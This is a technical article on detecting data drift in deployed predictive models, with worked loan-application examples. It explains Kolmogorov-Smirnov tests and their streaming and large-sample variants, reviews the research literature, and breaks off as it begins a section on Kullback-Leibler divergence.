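# Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kullback-Leibler tests for data drift in deployed predictive models

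## What drift monitoring compares

Drift monitoring checks whether the data reaching a deployed predictive model still resemble the data used to build it. A bank's default model, for example, estimates the probability that a loan will go unpaid from the applicant's income, debts and payment history. Analysts fit the model once, to past loans, and the bank then applies it to new applicants for months or years. Two common tools for comparing the old and new data are the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which dates from the 1930s and measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the log ratio of two distributions' probabilities.

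A model's performance can decline even when its code and coefficients don't change. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They applied the original coefficients to more than five million veterans a year and classified the top-scoring 10% as high-risk. The share of high-risk veterans who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% for those flagged on 2016 data to 14.3% for those flagged on 2020 data, which meant an estimated 18,288 additional false positives.

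Hospitalisations and deaths had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, and no software had failed. By the counts that Kolla and colleagues give, the score caught about 48% of these cases in both years, but because there were fewer cases, the flagged tenth of the population contained more people who were not cases. If the share caught had stayed exactly constant, the rarer outcomes alone would have lowered the proportion of flagged veterans who were cases from 18.3% to about 14.4%.

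Sometimes a decision by the model's users causes the drift. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. From February 2021 the median was 136, after the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Within the original group, the median was still 22.

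### Two samples and the gap between them

Input monitoring compares a reference sample, usually taken from training or validation data, with a current window of recent production data. The length of this window varies considerably. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* uses a rolling 14-day window on hospital records, partly because the average patient stayed just under two weeks. *CredWise* (2026), a paper on a system for assessing credit risk, compares whole calendar years of loans with a reference sample from 2007 to 2016. A shorter window reveals a change sooner, but it is noisier because it contains fewer cases.

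For example, a bank has a loan-default model and a reference sample of 50,000 applications, divided into five income bands that each hold 20% of the sample. This week the bank received 2,000 applications, and the incomes in them tend to be higher than those in the reference sample.

| Income band | Reference sample | This week | Reference, cumulative | This week, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
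| 1 (lowest) | 20% (10,000) | 16% (320) | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% (10,000) | 18% (360) | 40% | 34% |
| 3 | 20% (10,000) | 20% (400) | 60% | 54% |
| 4 | 20% (10,000) | 22% (440) | 80% | 76% |
| 5 (highest) | 20% (10,000) | 24% (480) | 100% | 100% |

Each entry in the two columns of shares is the proportion of applications in one band, so each column is a histogram in numeric form. The population stability index (PSI), which is built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is calculated from binned shares like these. The cumulative columns are running totals of the shares, starting from the lowest band. The lowest two bands contain 34% of this week's applicants, compared with 40% of the reference sample. If exact incomes are used instead of bands, the running total becomes a curve called the cumulative distribution. Its height at any income is the proportion of applicants who earn that much or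 less. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, D, is the largest vertical gap between two such curves.

Two samples from the same population will differ somewhat by chance. If applicants' incomes had stayed the same, the lowest band would hold 400 of the week's 2,000 applications on average, and chance would typically move that count by about 18 in either direction. The actual count was 320, which is 80 below the average. Statistical tests formalize this comparison by starting from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed. StatsRef's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* writes it as F(x) = G(x), meaning that the two cumulative distributions agree at every value. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Calculating it requires assuming that both samples are random and independent of each other, which is only roughly true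 of a week of loan applications.

A monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below some threshold, often 5%. At that threshold, a well-calibrated test on unchanged data raises a false alarm in about one check out of twenty. Power, the probability that the test raises an alarm when a given change has occurred, depends heavily on the size of the window. If only 200 applications had arrived, with the same 16% in the lowest band, the count would be 32 where the bank expected 40. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 6, so a real change in incomes could easily be mistaken for noise.

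### Changes in the inputs, the outcome and the relation between them

X stands for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome, here default or repayment. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for given inputs, and P(Y) is the overall frequency of the outcome.

Data drift is a change in P(X). The bank's shift towards higher incomes is one example, and a much more abrupt one occurred in US credit scores. During the pandemic, student-loan borrowers could stop paying without damaging their credit records. In March 2025, Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) estimated that more than nine million borrowers would see their scores drop significantly once late payments appeared on credit reports again. CBS News' *Student borrowers' credit scores are taking a hit. Here's why that matters* used New York Fed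 data to report that scores fell by more than 100 points for 2.2 million delinquent borrowers between January and March 2025. A lender with many such applicants would have seen P(X) change within a single quarter if its model used credit scores as an input.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same inputs come to imply a different risk. The Federal Reserve (2021) judged that pandemic forbearance, which let borrowers suspend payments, had probably made recent payment history a less reliable signal of credit risk. A borrower could have a clean record in 2020 because no bills had fallen due, rather than because they had kept up with payments, as in 2019. A follow-up by the Federal Reserve (2024) grouped borrowers into 20-point credit score bins and found that delinquency had risen most in the lower bins. A model trained on the old link between score and default would understate the risk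 of those borrowers.

The veterans' score shows a change in outcome frequency, P(Y). This frequency is an average of P(Y|X) over the inputs, so it can change for either of the reasons above. If, for example, default rates in the five income bands are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2%, the reference mix gives an overall default rate of 6.0% and this week's mix gives 5.6%, although no band has become safer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines prior probability shift as a change in P(Y) while the distribution of inputs within each outcome class stays fixed, as when defaulters become more common but their characteristics are distributed as before. Several common performance measures depend on P(Y). Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that accuracy and precision (the share of flagged cases that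 prove correct) can change with P(Y) even when P(Y|X) does not, and can trigger false alarms for concept drift.

Papers use the same terms for different kinds of drift, so the formulas are a safer guide than the names. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data. They note that other authors call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" or "data drift" and reserve "real drift" or "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X). Some medical papers use "concept drift" for a decline in the model's performance, which any of these changes can cause but which is not itself a change in the data.

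Faulty data can look like drift. If an upstream system starts to send monthly income in a field meant for yearly income, the observed P(X) shifts sharply even though the applicants are the same people. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of model monitoring, separates "natural" drift, such as a change in customers' behaviour, from drift caused by broken pipelines and mismatched data formats. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) argues that corruption changes the recorded inputs but not the relation that the model should learn, so a team that adapts its model to the corrupted feed adds a second error to the first.

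### Outcomes that arrive late, or never

A lender can measure P(X) on the day applications arrive, but measuring P(Y|X) also requires outcomes, which take a long time for loans. Under the international banking rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a borrower generally counts as in default when a payment is more than 90 days overdue or when the bank judges full repayment unlikely, and banks must base their default probabilities on one-year default rates. The bank in the running example learns after a year whether a loan has defaulted, so it cannot use this week's 2,000 applications to measure this week's errors.

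In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice the charges. It lasts months to years for insurance claims and sometimes years in medicine. Solozobov injected artificial drift into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that needed no outcomes detected every case in which the inputs changed. It missed concept drift that left the input distribution, P(X), unchanged, which by definition a comparison of inputs cannot detect.

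Waiting for outcomes can delay the detection of drift, an effect that *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured on a simulated mental-health model. In the simulation, which ran at 300 cases a day, the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. When outcomes were available immediately, a detector set to respond to a drop of more than 5% fired soon after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a week late, it fired several simulation steps later, with each step lasting about 1.7 days. With a delay of a year, or 219 steps, the detector did not fire before the simulation ended.

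How much a delay in outcomes matters depends on how fast the world is changing. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the time the drift takes to finish. At a ratio of 0.25, an outcome arrives before the new relation has fully replaced the old one. At 1, the incoming outcomes mix the two, and at 2, the old relation has vanished before its outcomes arrive. If borrowers' behaviour changed over six months, the bank with its one-year wait would have a ratio of 2, and its newest error figures would reflect only the old behaviour.

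Some outcomes never arrive. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and these can be a small minority of applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to the online lender LendingClub. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of the loans defaulted. The lender rejected the other 337,277, so nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Error monitoring on such data covers only the applicants the lender selected, about 14% of the total.

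### New limits, recalibration and retraining

People use "updating" for three different responses to an alarm. The mildest is to re-estimate the control limits, the values of a monitored statistic beyond which a team treats the process as changed. The team sets new limits from newer data, with a new reference sample if necessary, and leaves the model as it is. The bank, for example, might decide that the move towards higher incomes is permanent and use recent weeks as its new reference sample. The alarms would stop, but every applicant would receive the same predicted probability as before.

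Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities without refitting the model. If loans with a predicted default risk of 5% default at a rate of 8%, the bank can map 5% to 8% and correct the other predictions by a similar rule. The applicants' ranking stays the same as long as the rule always maps higher predictions to higher corrected values. Retraining fits the model again on newer data, which may change the weight of income or payment history and therefore the ranking.

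The difference matters because a model's probabilities can become less accurate even as its ranking improves. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on 455,496 later visits. They measured ranking by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who went home. The AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. Over the same years, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed admission rates, grew from 0.012 to 0.047, and the forecast of beds needed went from almost exact to wrong by 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every six months cut the calibration error to 0.026 and the bed error to about 4, and also improved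 the ranking. Williams and colleagues did not try recalibration alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain it would have achieved. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns of a similar problem in lending, where a lender who reports only a ranking measure can understate a real change in default probabilities.

Professional guidance distinguishes between ways to repair a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a non-binding document aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as options when a model's performance departs from expectations. Davis and colleagues add the correction of technical errors, and caution that retraining on recent cases may do no better than recalibration. Neither list includes new control limits,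 which is reasonable because they don't repair the model. Their practical advantage is that an input monitor can set them without outcomes. Recalibration and retraining both need outcomes, and the bank's newest loans with known outcomes are already a year old.

### Four views of what to monitor

One approach is to test each input for a difference, as *AEGIS*, a scheme for overseeing medical AI, does with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on every monitored variable. A second is to measure the size of the difference, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence or the PSI, and act only when it exceeds a chosen threshold. A third, borrowed from industrial quality control, is to chart a statistic over time and respond when it crosses a control limit. Several of the clinical projects that *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reviews do this. The last is to monitor the model's errors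 instead. The rationale is that a change in the inputs needs no repair until it harms the predictions.

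## The case for testing each input with Kolmogorov-Smirnov

A bank's default model may use dozens of inputs, and their distributions usually have different shapes. Incomes have a long upper tail, ages start abruptly at 18, and loan amounts cluster at round numbers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits this variety because it doesn't assume a particular distribution. It also needs no bins, so nobody has to choose their number or edges. If an input is continuous and the cases are independent, the bank knows in advance how often the test will raise a false alarm. The bank can apply the same rule to every such input on the day the data arrive.

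Andrei Kolmogorov introduced the one-sample test, which compares a sample with a fully specified theoretical distribution, in *Sulla determinazione empirica di una legge di distribuzione* (1933). Nikolai Smirnov extended it to two samples in 1939, and his *Table for Estimating the Goodness of Fit of Empirical Distributions* (1948) tabulated the probabilities for large samples. Feller's *On the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Limit Theorems for Empirical Distributions* (1948) simplified the proofs. Massey's *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit* (1951) gave practitioners a table of critical values for the one-sample test, with worked examples. Drift monitoring normally uses the two-sample test because the reference data are themselves a sample.

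### Building D from two sorted samples

To calculate D, one sorts both samples into a single list and moves up it from the smallest value, keeping a running share for each sample. Hodges, in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test*, works through a sequence of ten values, six from one sample and four from the other. With invented incomes attached, in thousands of dollars, the sequence looks like this:

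| Income | Sample | Reference share so far | New share so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Reference | 1/6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 24 | New | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.08 |
| 28 | Reference | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0.08 |
| 31 | New | 2/6 | 2/4 | 0.17 |
| 35 | Reference | 3/6 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 39 | Reference | 4/6 | 2/4 | 0.17 |
| 44 | New | 4/6 | 3/4 | 0.08 |
| 48 | New | 4/6 | 4/4 | 0.33 |
| 55 | Reference | 5/6 | 4/4 | 0.17 |
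| 62 | Reference | 6/6 | 4/4 | 0 |

The largest gap is one third, at an income of 48, so D = 0.33. Both cumulative curves are flat between neighbouring incomes, so no larger gap can occur between the rows of the table.

Hodges draws the same calculation as a staircase on graph paper, with a step to the right for each value from the first sample and a step up for each value from the second. If the two samples mix evenly, the staircase stays close to the diagonal. D corresponds to the staircase's greatest distance from the diagonal.

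### Why one critical value serves every continuous input

If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, all 210 orderings of the six old and four new values are equally likely. By Hodges' count, only 16 keep the gap below one third throughout, so the other 194 produce a D at least as large as the one in the table. The p-value is therefore 194/210, or 0.92, and the example contains no evidence of drift.

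This calculation uses only the order of the incomes, not their amounts. If the bank took the logarithm of every income or converted dollars to euros, D and its p-value would stay the same. MIT's *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* (2015), a set of lecture notes, proves the general result by replacing each value x with F(x), the height of the population's cumulative distribution at x. If F is continuous, the replaced values are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the shape of F, and the largest gap between the two curves does not change. The probabilities for D under the null hypothesis are therefore the same for incomes, ages and debt ratios.

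Counting orderings becomes laborious as the samples grow, so software switches to a large-sample formula. Let n be the size of the reference sample and m the size of the current window. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that √(nm/(n+m)) · D reaches some value M approaches

2[exp(−2M²) − exp(−8M²) + exp(−18M²) − …].

The scaling factor compensates for chance gaps shrinking as the samples grow. At any point x, the observed gap between two samples from the same population has variance F(x)(1 − F(x)) · (1/n + 1/m), and multiplying the gap by √(nm/(n+m)) makes its variance independent of n and m.

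For a 5% false alarm rate the first term of the series is almost enough. Setting 2·exp(−2M²) = 0.05 gives M = √(ln(40)/2) = 1.358, and the MIT notes show that the later terms change the resulting probability by less than one millionth. The test thus rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when

D > 1.358 · √((n+m)/(nm)).

For a 1% level the constant is 1.63.

### The week of loan applications

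With the bank's 50,000 reference applications and 2,000 new ones, the square root is 0.0228 and the critical value is 0.031. The cumulative shares of the two samples differ by 0.06 at the top of both the second and third income bands. The exact incomes could produce a wider gap inside a band, but if the largest gap is at a band edge, D = 0.06. That is almost twice the critical value, so the test rejects the null hypothesis, with a p-value of about two in a million.

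With only 200 applications, the critical value would be 0.096, and the same D would not trigger an alarm. Enlarging the reference sample would help very little, because the smaller sample contributes nearly all the noise. For 2,000 applications, even an unlimited reference sample would lower the critical value only from 0.0310 to 0.0304.

Massey gave a lower bound on the test's power, and the same reasoning works for two samples. At the point where the true curves are furthest apart, the observed gap has a standard deviation of at most half the square root above, or 0.0114 here. A true gap of 0.06 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the critical value, so the test would detect it in a window of 2,000 applications at least 99% of the time.

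Massey also compared the test with the chi-square test, which sorts the data into bins and compares the counts. With 2,000 cases and a 5% level, the smallest deviation that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was guaranteed to detect at least half the time was 0.030. For the chi-square test, with bins chosen to suit the sample size, it was 0.063. Massey attributed part of the difference to the information that binning discards. However, the comparison favours Kolmogorov-Smirnov because Massey measured each deviation by its largest cumulative gap, the quantity D estimates. A change that moves cases back and forth between neighbouring bins produces small cumulative gaps, and a chi-square test may detect it more easily.

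### Shifts in the middle, the spread and the tails

The test responds best to a change that moves many cases past the middle of the distribution in one direction. Suppose an input is normally distributed and its mean rises by δ standard deviations. The old and new cumulative curves are furthest apart halfway between the two means, where the gap is

D = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1,

with Φ standing for the cumulative standard normal distribution. For small shifts this is about 0.4δ. The bank's critical value of 0.031 therefore corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.08 standard deviations. If the logarithm of income had a standard deviation of 0.6, that would mean a rise of about 5% in everyone's income.

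Simulations by three IBM researchers agree with the formula. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and Ba (2023), in *Two-sample KS test with approxQuantile in Apache Spark*, drew pairs of samples of 10,000 from normal distributions whose means were one standard deviation apart. D ranged from 0.37 to 0.40 over 20 repetitions, and the formula gives 0.38. When they doubled the variance and kept the mean fixed, D ranged only from 0.08 to 0.10. Doubling an input's variance therefore raises D about as much as moving its mean by a fifth of a standard deviation.

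A test designed for one kind of change is usually better at detecting it than a general test. Hodges describes the two-sample test as not very powerful against a simple shift, and considers this a natural consequence of its generality. For a normal input, a comparison of means on the bank's two samples would reach its 5% threshold at a shift of about 0.045 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for Kolmogorov-Smirnov. These figures slightly overstate the difference, because chance tends to push the largest observed gap above the true one. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is consistent, meaning that as both samples grow, the probability of detecting any fixed difference between two distributions approaches 1. In very large samples, that includes differences too small to matter.

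Changes in the tails are much harder to detect. The test applies the same critical value everywhere, but the noise in the observed gap depends on F(x)(1 − F(x)), which is 0.25 at the median and only about 0.01 at the first percentile. In the loan example, the critical value of 0.031 is 2.7 standard deviations of noise at the median and almost 14 at the first percentile.

If the share of applicants with incomes below the reference sample's first percentile rose from 1% to 2%, the bank would receive 40 such applications in a week instead of 20, which would hardly ever happen by chance. But the gap at that point would be only 0.01, a third of the test's threshold. The share would have to rise to about 4% before the change in the tail could trigger an alarm by itself. This weakness matters in lending because the applicants with the lowest incomes or the highest debts may account for many of the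 defaults.

The same limit applies to faults that affect few records. If an upstream system sets 2% of incomes to zero, no cumulative share can move by more than two percentage points, so the true gap stays below 0.031 however wrong the altered values are. Counting zeros would expose this fault on the first day. Testing each input alone can also miss drift because, as Hinder and colleagues note, drift can consist entirely of a change in the correlation between inputs.

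### Ties, categories and small samples

The test statistic D, the largest gap between the cumulative curves, has the same null distribution for every input only when the data are continuous. When many cases share the same value, the curves rise in jumps and D can occur only at a jump. As MIT's notes prove, D then tends to be smaller than it would be for continuous data, so the usual critical value is too high. This lowers the false alarm rate below its nominal level, but also reduces the test's power to detect drift.

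The effect depends on how coarse the data are. Massey found that grouping a large sample usually makes little difference, but that a very small number of categories can matter at any sample size. If the bank stored and tested only the five income bands, the false alarm rate would be about 1% instead of 5%, though a D of 0.06 would still lead to rejection.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can lose much of its sensitivity on a yes/no input. Suppose that 10% of reference applicants are self-employed. At a nominal 5% level, the test would raise a false alarm less than once in 100,000 checks, but the share of self-employed applicants would have to reach 13.1% to trigger an alarm. A direct comparison of the two proportions would trigger one at 11.3%. Categories without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, have no meaningful cumulative curve. A chi-square test is better for both kinds of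 input.

Small samples cause a related problem, because D can take only a limited number of values. With 20 cases in each sample, the attainable p-values nearest to 5% are 3.35% and 8.11%, so a test at the 5% level really operates at 3.35%. With samples of 19 and 20, D can take many more values, and a test at almost exactly 5% is possible. Hodges found that the large-sample formula can also be inaccurate. In the two cases checked with two samples of 12, its p-values were wrong by 9% and 23%. Adding one observation to one of the samples raised the error to between 38% and 180%. Exact calculation avoids these errors, and according to the MIT notes, the statistical software R uses it whenever the product of the two sample sizes is below 10,000. For a bank with thousands of applications a week, ties are a more serious concern than small samples.

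### Testing a stream of data

A weekly check suits loan applications, but a company that screens card payments may want to test again after every transaction. Repeating the whole calculation each time is wasteful, because each transaction adds only one value to the window and removes one. With 52,000 values in the two samples, sorting them again takes roughly 800,000 comparisons.

dos Reis, Flach and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, removed most of this work. Their method keeps all the values in sorted order and stores a running difference G beside each one. For the bank, G at a given income would be the number of reference applicants at or below that income, minus 25 times the number of new applicants at or below it. The factor of 25 balances the two sample sizes, 50,000 and 2,000. D is then the largest absolute value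 of G divided by 50,000.

When an application arrives, G falls by 25 at the applicant's income and at every higher one. When the oldest application leaves the window, G rises by 25 from that applicant's income upwards. The method stores the values in a randomised search tree, where it can record "subtract 25" once for a whole branch instead of visiting every value on it. The tree also stores its largest and smallest G. An update therefore takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, and D is available immediately afterwards. The result is the same as the ordinary test's. The only restriction is that the ratio of the sample sizes must stay constant, which it does when both have a fixed length. The Python library Frouros implements the method as *IncrementalKSTest*.

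dos Reis and colleagues used the test to decide when a classifier needed new labelled data. Their system monitored the inputs without labels and requested a batch of true outcomes only after an alarm. They report that this greatly reduced the number of labels needed and lowered accuracy only slightly. The scheme depends on someone being able to supply labels on request, which may be possible for photographs but not for new loans.

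KSWIN (Kolmogorov-Smirnov Windowing) is a lighter method that keeps only the latest n values. *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020) introduced it, and *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) describes its steps. KSWIN sets aside the newest r values, draws another r at random from the older ones, and applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the two groups. It reports drift if D exceeds the critical value.

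By default, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN* uses a window of 100 values, groups of 30 and a significance level of 0.5%. With groups this small, D has to exceed about 0.45 to signal drift. For a normally distributed input, that means a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, some fifteen times the shift that the bank's weekly test can flag. The defaults therefore suit large, abrupt changes. The documentation describes the significance level as very sensitive and recommends keeping it below 1%, which makes sense for a test that runs again with each new value.

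Because of its short memory, KSWIN can also miss slow drift and changes in a stream that alternates between two states. Its comparison data come from the recent past, so during a slow drift both groups move together and the difference between them may never become large. For alternating streams, *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* describes a worst case in which the samples happen to come from the same phase of the cycle every time, so the two groups look alike although the stream keeps changing. A fixed reference sample from training avoids the problem with slow drift, and the incremental test can use one.

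*From XAI to MLOps* also states that using KSWIN to detect concept drift assumes that any change in P(X) will bring a change in P(Y|X). The calculation of D does not support that assumption.

### Testing very large samples

Some companies have trouble with the volume of data rather than the frequency of testing. Eck and colleagues worked on retail demand forecasts for thousands of products, using Apache Spark, a system that spreads data processing over many machines. Spark had a one-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but no two-sample version, and sorting every input in full takes a lot of computation.

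One method replaces each sample with a summary of its approximate quantiles, the values below which given shares of the data lie. Straight lines between these points give an approximate cumulative curve. If a curve has *a* points and each quantile has an error of at most ε in rank, the curve's error should be no more than 1/(*a* − 1) + ε. The error in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is at most the sum of the two curves' errors, so a team can choose the number of points based on how precise D needs to be.

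One simulation modelled on the retail system drew a reference sample of 84,000 cases and a weekly window of 7,000 from the same distribution. Over 20 repetitions, the approximate D never differed from the exact D by more than 0.0002. At a 20% significance level, the exact test raised 8 false alarms and the approximate test raised 7. The expected number was 4, but 20 repetitions are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

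The approximation was less accurate in a test on real measurements of light intensity, with about a million values in each sample. The exact D was 0.229 and the approximate D 0.265. Eck and colleagues call the results similar, and both lead to rejection, but the difference of 0.035 is far larger than the 0.002 their error bound should allow. Tied values may be the cause, since light sensors may record many identical readings and a straight line smooths over the jumps these create. An earlier method by Lall, which runs the test directly on a compressed summary of the data, needed fewer stored points in all five comparisons. The main advantage of the Spark version is convenience, as it takes about 15 lines of code and uses a built-in Spark function.

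### Testing the model's outputs

The experiments in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) gave the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test much of its standing in machine learning. They examined how many new cases a test needs to detect that the data have changed. They mainly used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

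Rabanser and colleagues altered the test set in ten ways. They added random noise at three strengths, and rotated, shifted and enlarged the images by three amounts. They also removed examples of one class, modified images to mislead the classifier, and combined some of these changes. In most cases they varied the share of affected images between 10%, 50% and 100%. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 images at a 5% significance level, and every result is an average over five random splits of the data.

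An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of condensing it before testing. The most successful method used a classifier trained on the original data to output a probability for each of the ten classes. They ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each probability and corrected for the number of tests. The table shows the proportion of simulated shifts that three of the methods detected.

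| New images tested | KS on raw pixels | KS on output probabilities | Best multivariate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 20% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | not run |

The multivariate test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares all the dimensions at once and requires a lot of computation for large samples. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests did about as well, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the correction for multiple tests is strict.

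The results for individual shifts differed widely from the averages. With 10,000 images, the tests on output probabilities detected strong noise every time, medium noise in 37% of cases and weak noise in 10%. They detected the removal of examples from one class in 7% of cases with 200 images and in 70% with 10,000. When a test set contained only zeros, some of them rotated or shifted, 20 images were enough to detect the change every time. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 84% when the change affected all of them and 54% when it affected a tenth, which is consistent with the limit on D when only a small share of images is affected.

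The tests also found an unplanned difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, supposedly a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Rabanser and colleagues judged the difference harmless to the classifier. With COIL-100, a collection of object photographs, they put views from one side in the reference sample and views from the other side in the test sample. The tests correctly flagged the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

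Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the approach with stronger classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They found that Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the output probabilities were still very effective, but objected to the amount of computation, since each check compares the window with the whole reference sample. They proposed calculating in advance a bound on how often the model should be confident on unchanged data, and raising an alarm when a window violates it. In their experiments, this detector was more powerful overall and needed about 100,000 times less computation. A bank with 50,000 reference applications would hardly notice the saved computation, but might benefit from the greater power.

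These detection rates come from artificially damaged images and do not carry over to loan data. The bank can still use the technique with little extra work, because a default model already produces a predicted probability for every applicant, and the bank can test that probability like any other input. This single test covers changes that move the model's predictions, but it can miss changes that cancel out, such as a rise in incomes together with a rise in debts. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, but they expect them to be rare when nobody is trying to evade detection. Testing the individual inputs as well would reveal these changes and show which inputs they came from.

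### Using D as a measure of the shift

Most monitors compare D with its critical value and report only whether the test rejects. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) propose using D itself to measure how far the data have moved. They studied a traffic-light controller that learned by trial and error in a simulation of one junction in Orem, Utah, using traffic counts from 7 to 8 a.m. They then tested it on other hours of the same day and measured how the distribution of vehicles across the junction's eight groups of movements had changed.

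| Hour | D from training hour | Share of vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

The total number of vehicles also differed between these hours, and heavier traffic causes delays under any controller. This effect is large in the last two rows, where travel time doubles while D hardly changes. Tonguz and Taschin therefore simulated 91 combinations of traffic volume and distribution to separate the two effects. They estimate that an increase of 0.02 in D lengthens travel time by 42% on average, and that 500 more vehicles an hour lengthen it by 76%. They suggest that a transport department could stop using the controller when D reaches 0.04, because travel time has roughly doubled by then.

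The argument for D is that a junction can absorb many small deviations but not a large one in a single direction of traffic. The evidence for preferring D to other measures is thin, however. No experiment compares it with the Wasserstein distance, which takes the whole difference between two distributions into account, and that comparison is left to future work. The 91 scenarios cover values of D from 0 to 0.6 in steps of about 0.1, which is a coarse basis for a cut-off of 0.04.

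Their formula also departs from the usual definition. As printed, it takes the largest difference between the shares of individual traffic movements, not between cumulative shares. For the bank's income bands this would give 0.04, the difference in both the lowest and the highest band, while the cumulative D is 0.06. Comparing individual shares may well be more sensible for traffic movements, which have no natural order, but the result is not a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

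A fixed cut-off has one clear advantage over a critical value in that it does not shrink as the data grow. With 20,000 applications a week instead of 2,000, the bank's critical value would fall from 0.031 to 0.011, and the test would reject for much smaller changes in income. A cut-off of 0.04 would not change. But that figure comes from a junction in Utah, so the bank would have to work out how large D can get before its own default predictions become too inaccurate.

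## The case for measuring the size of the change with Kullback-Leibler divergence

How much effort a drift alarm deserves depends partly on how far the data have moved. A p-value is a poor measure of this because it depends on both the size of the change and the number of cases. If this week's shift in the five income bands appeared in windows of different sizes, a chi-square test on the bands would give a p-value of 0.40 for 200 applications, about seven in 100 million for 2,000, and practically zero for 20,000. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference shares would be 0.0101 in all three cases. A bank that monitors the divergence can choose a threshold based on how much change it can tolerate and, as with a fixed cut-off for D, keep that threshold as the business grows.

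### An average log ratio

In *On information and sufficiency*, Kullback and Leibler (1951) generalised the definition of information that Claude Shannon had developed for communication. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, they introduced the divergence for discrimination, the problem of working out which of two populations a sample came from. Drift monitoring is a version of that problem.

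Let p be the share of the current window in a given band and q the share of the reference sample. Then

KL(current, reference) = Σ p · ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over all the bands. For continuous variables, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information* replaces the shares with densities and the sum with an integral. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Base 2 would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

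| Income band | Reference, q | This week, p | ln(p/q) | p · ln(p/q) | (p − q) · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.223 | −0.0357 | 0.0089 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.105 | −0.0190 | 0.0021 |
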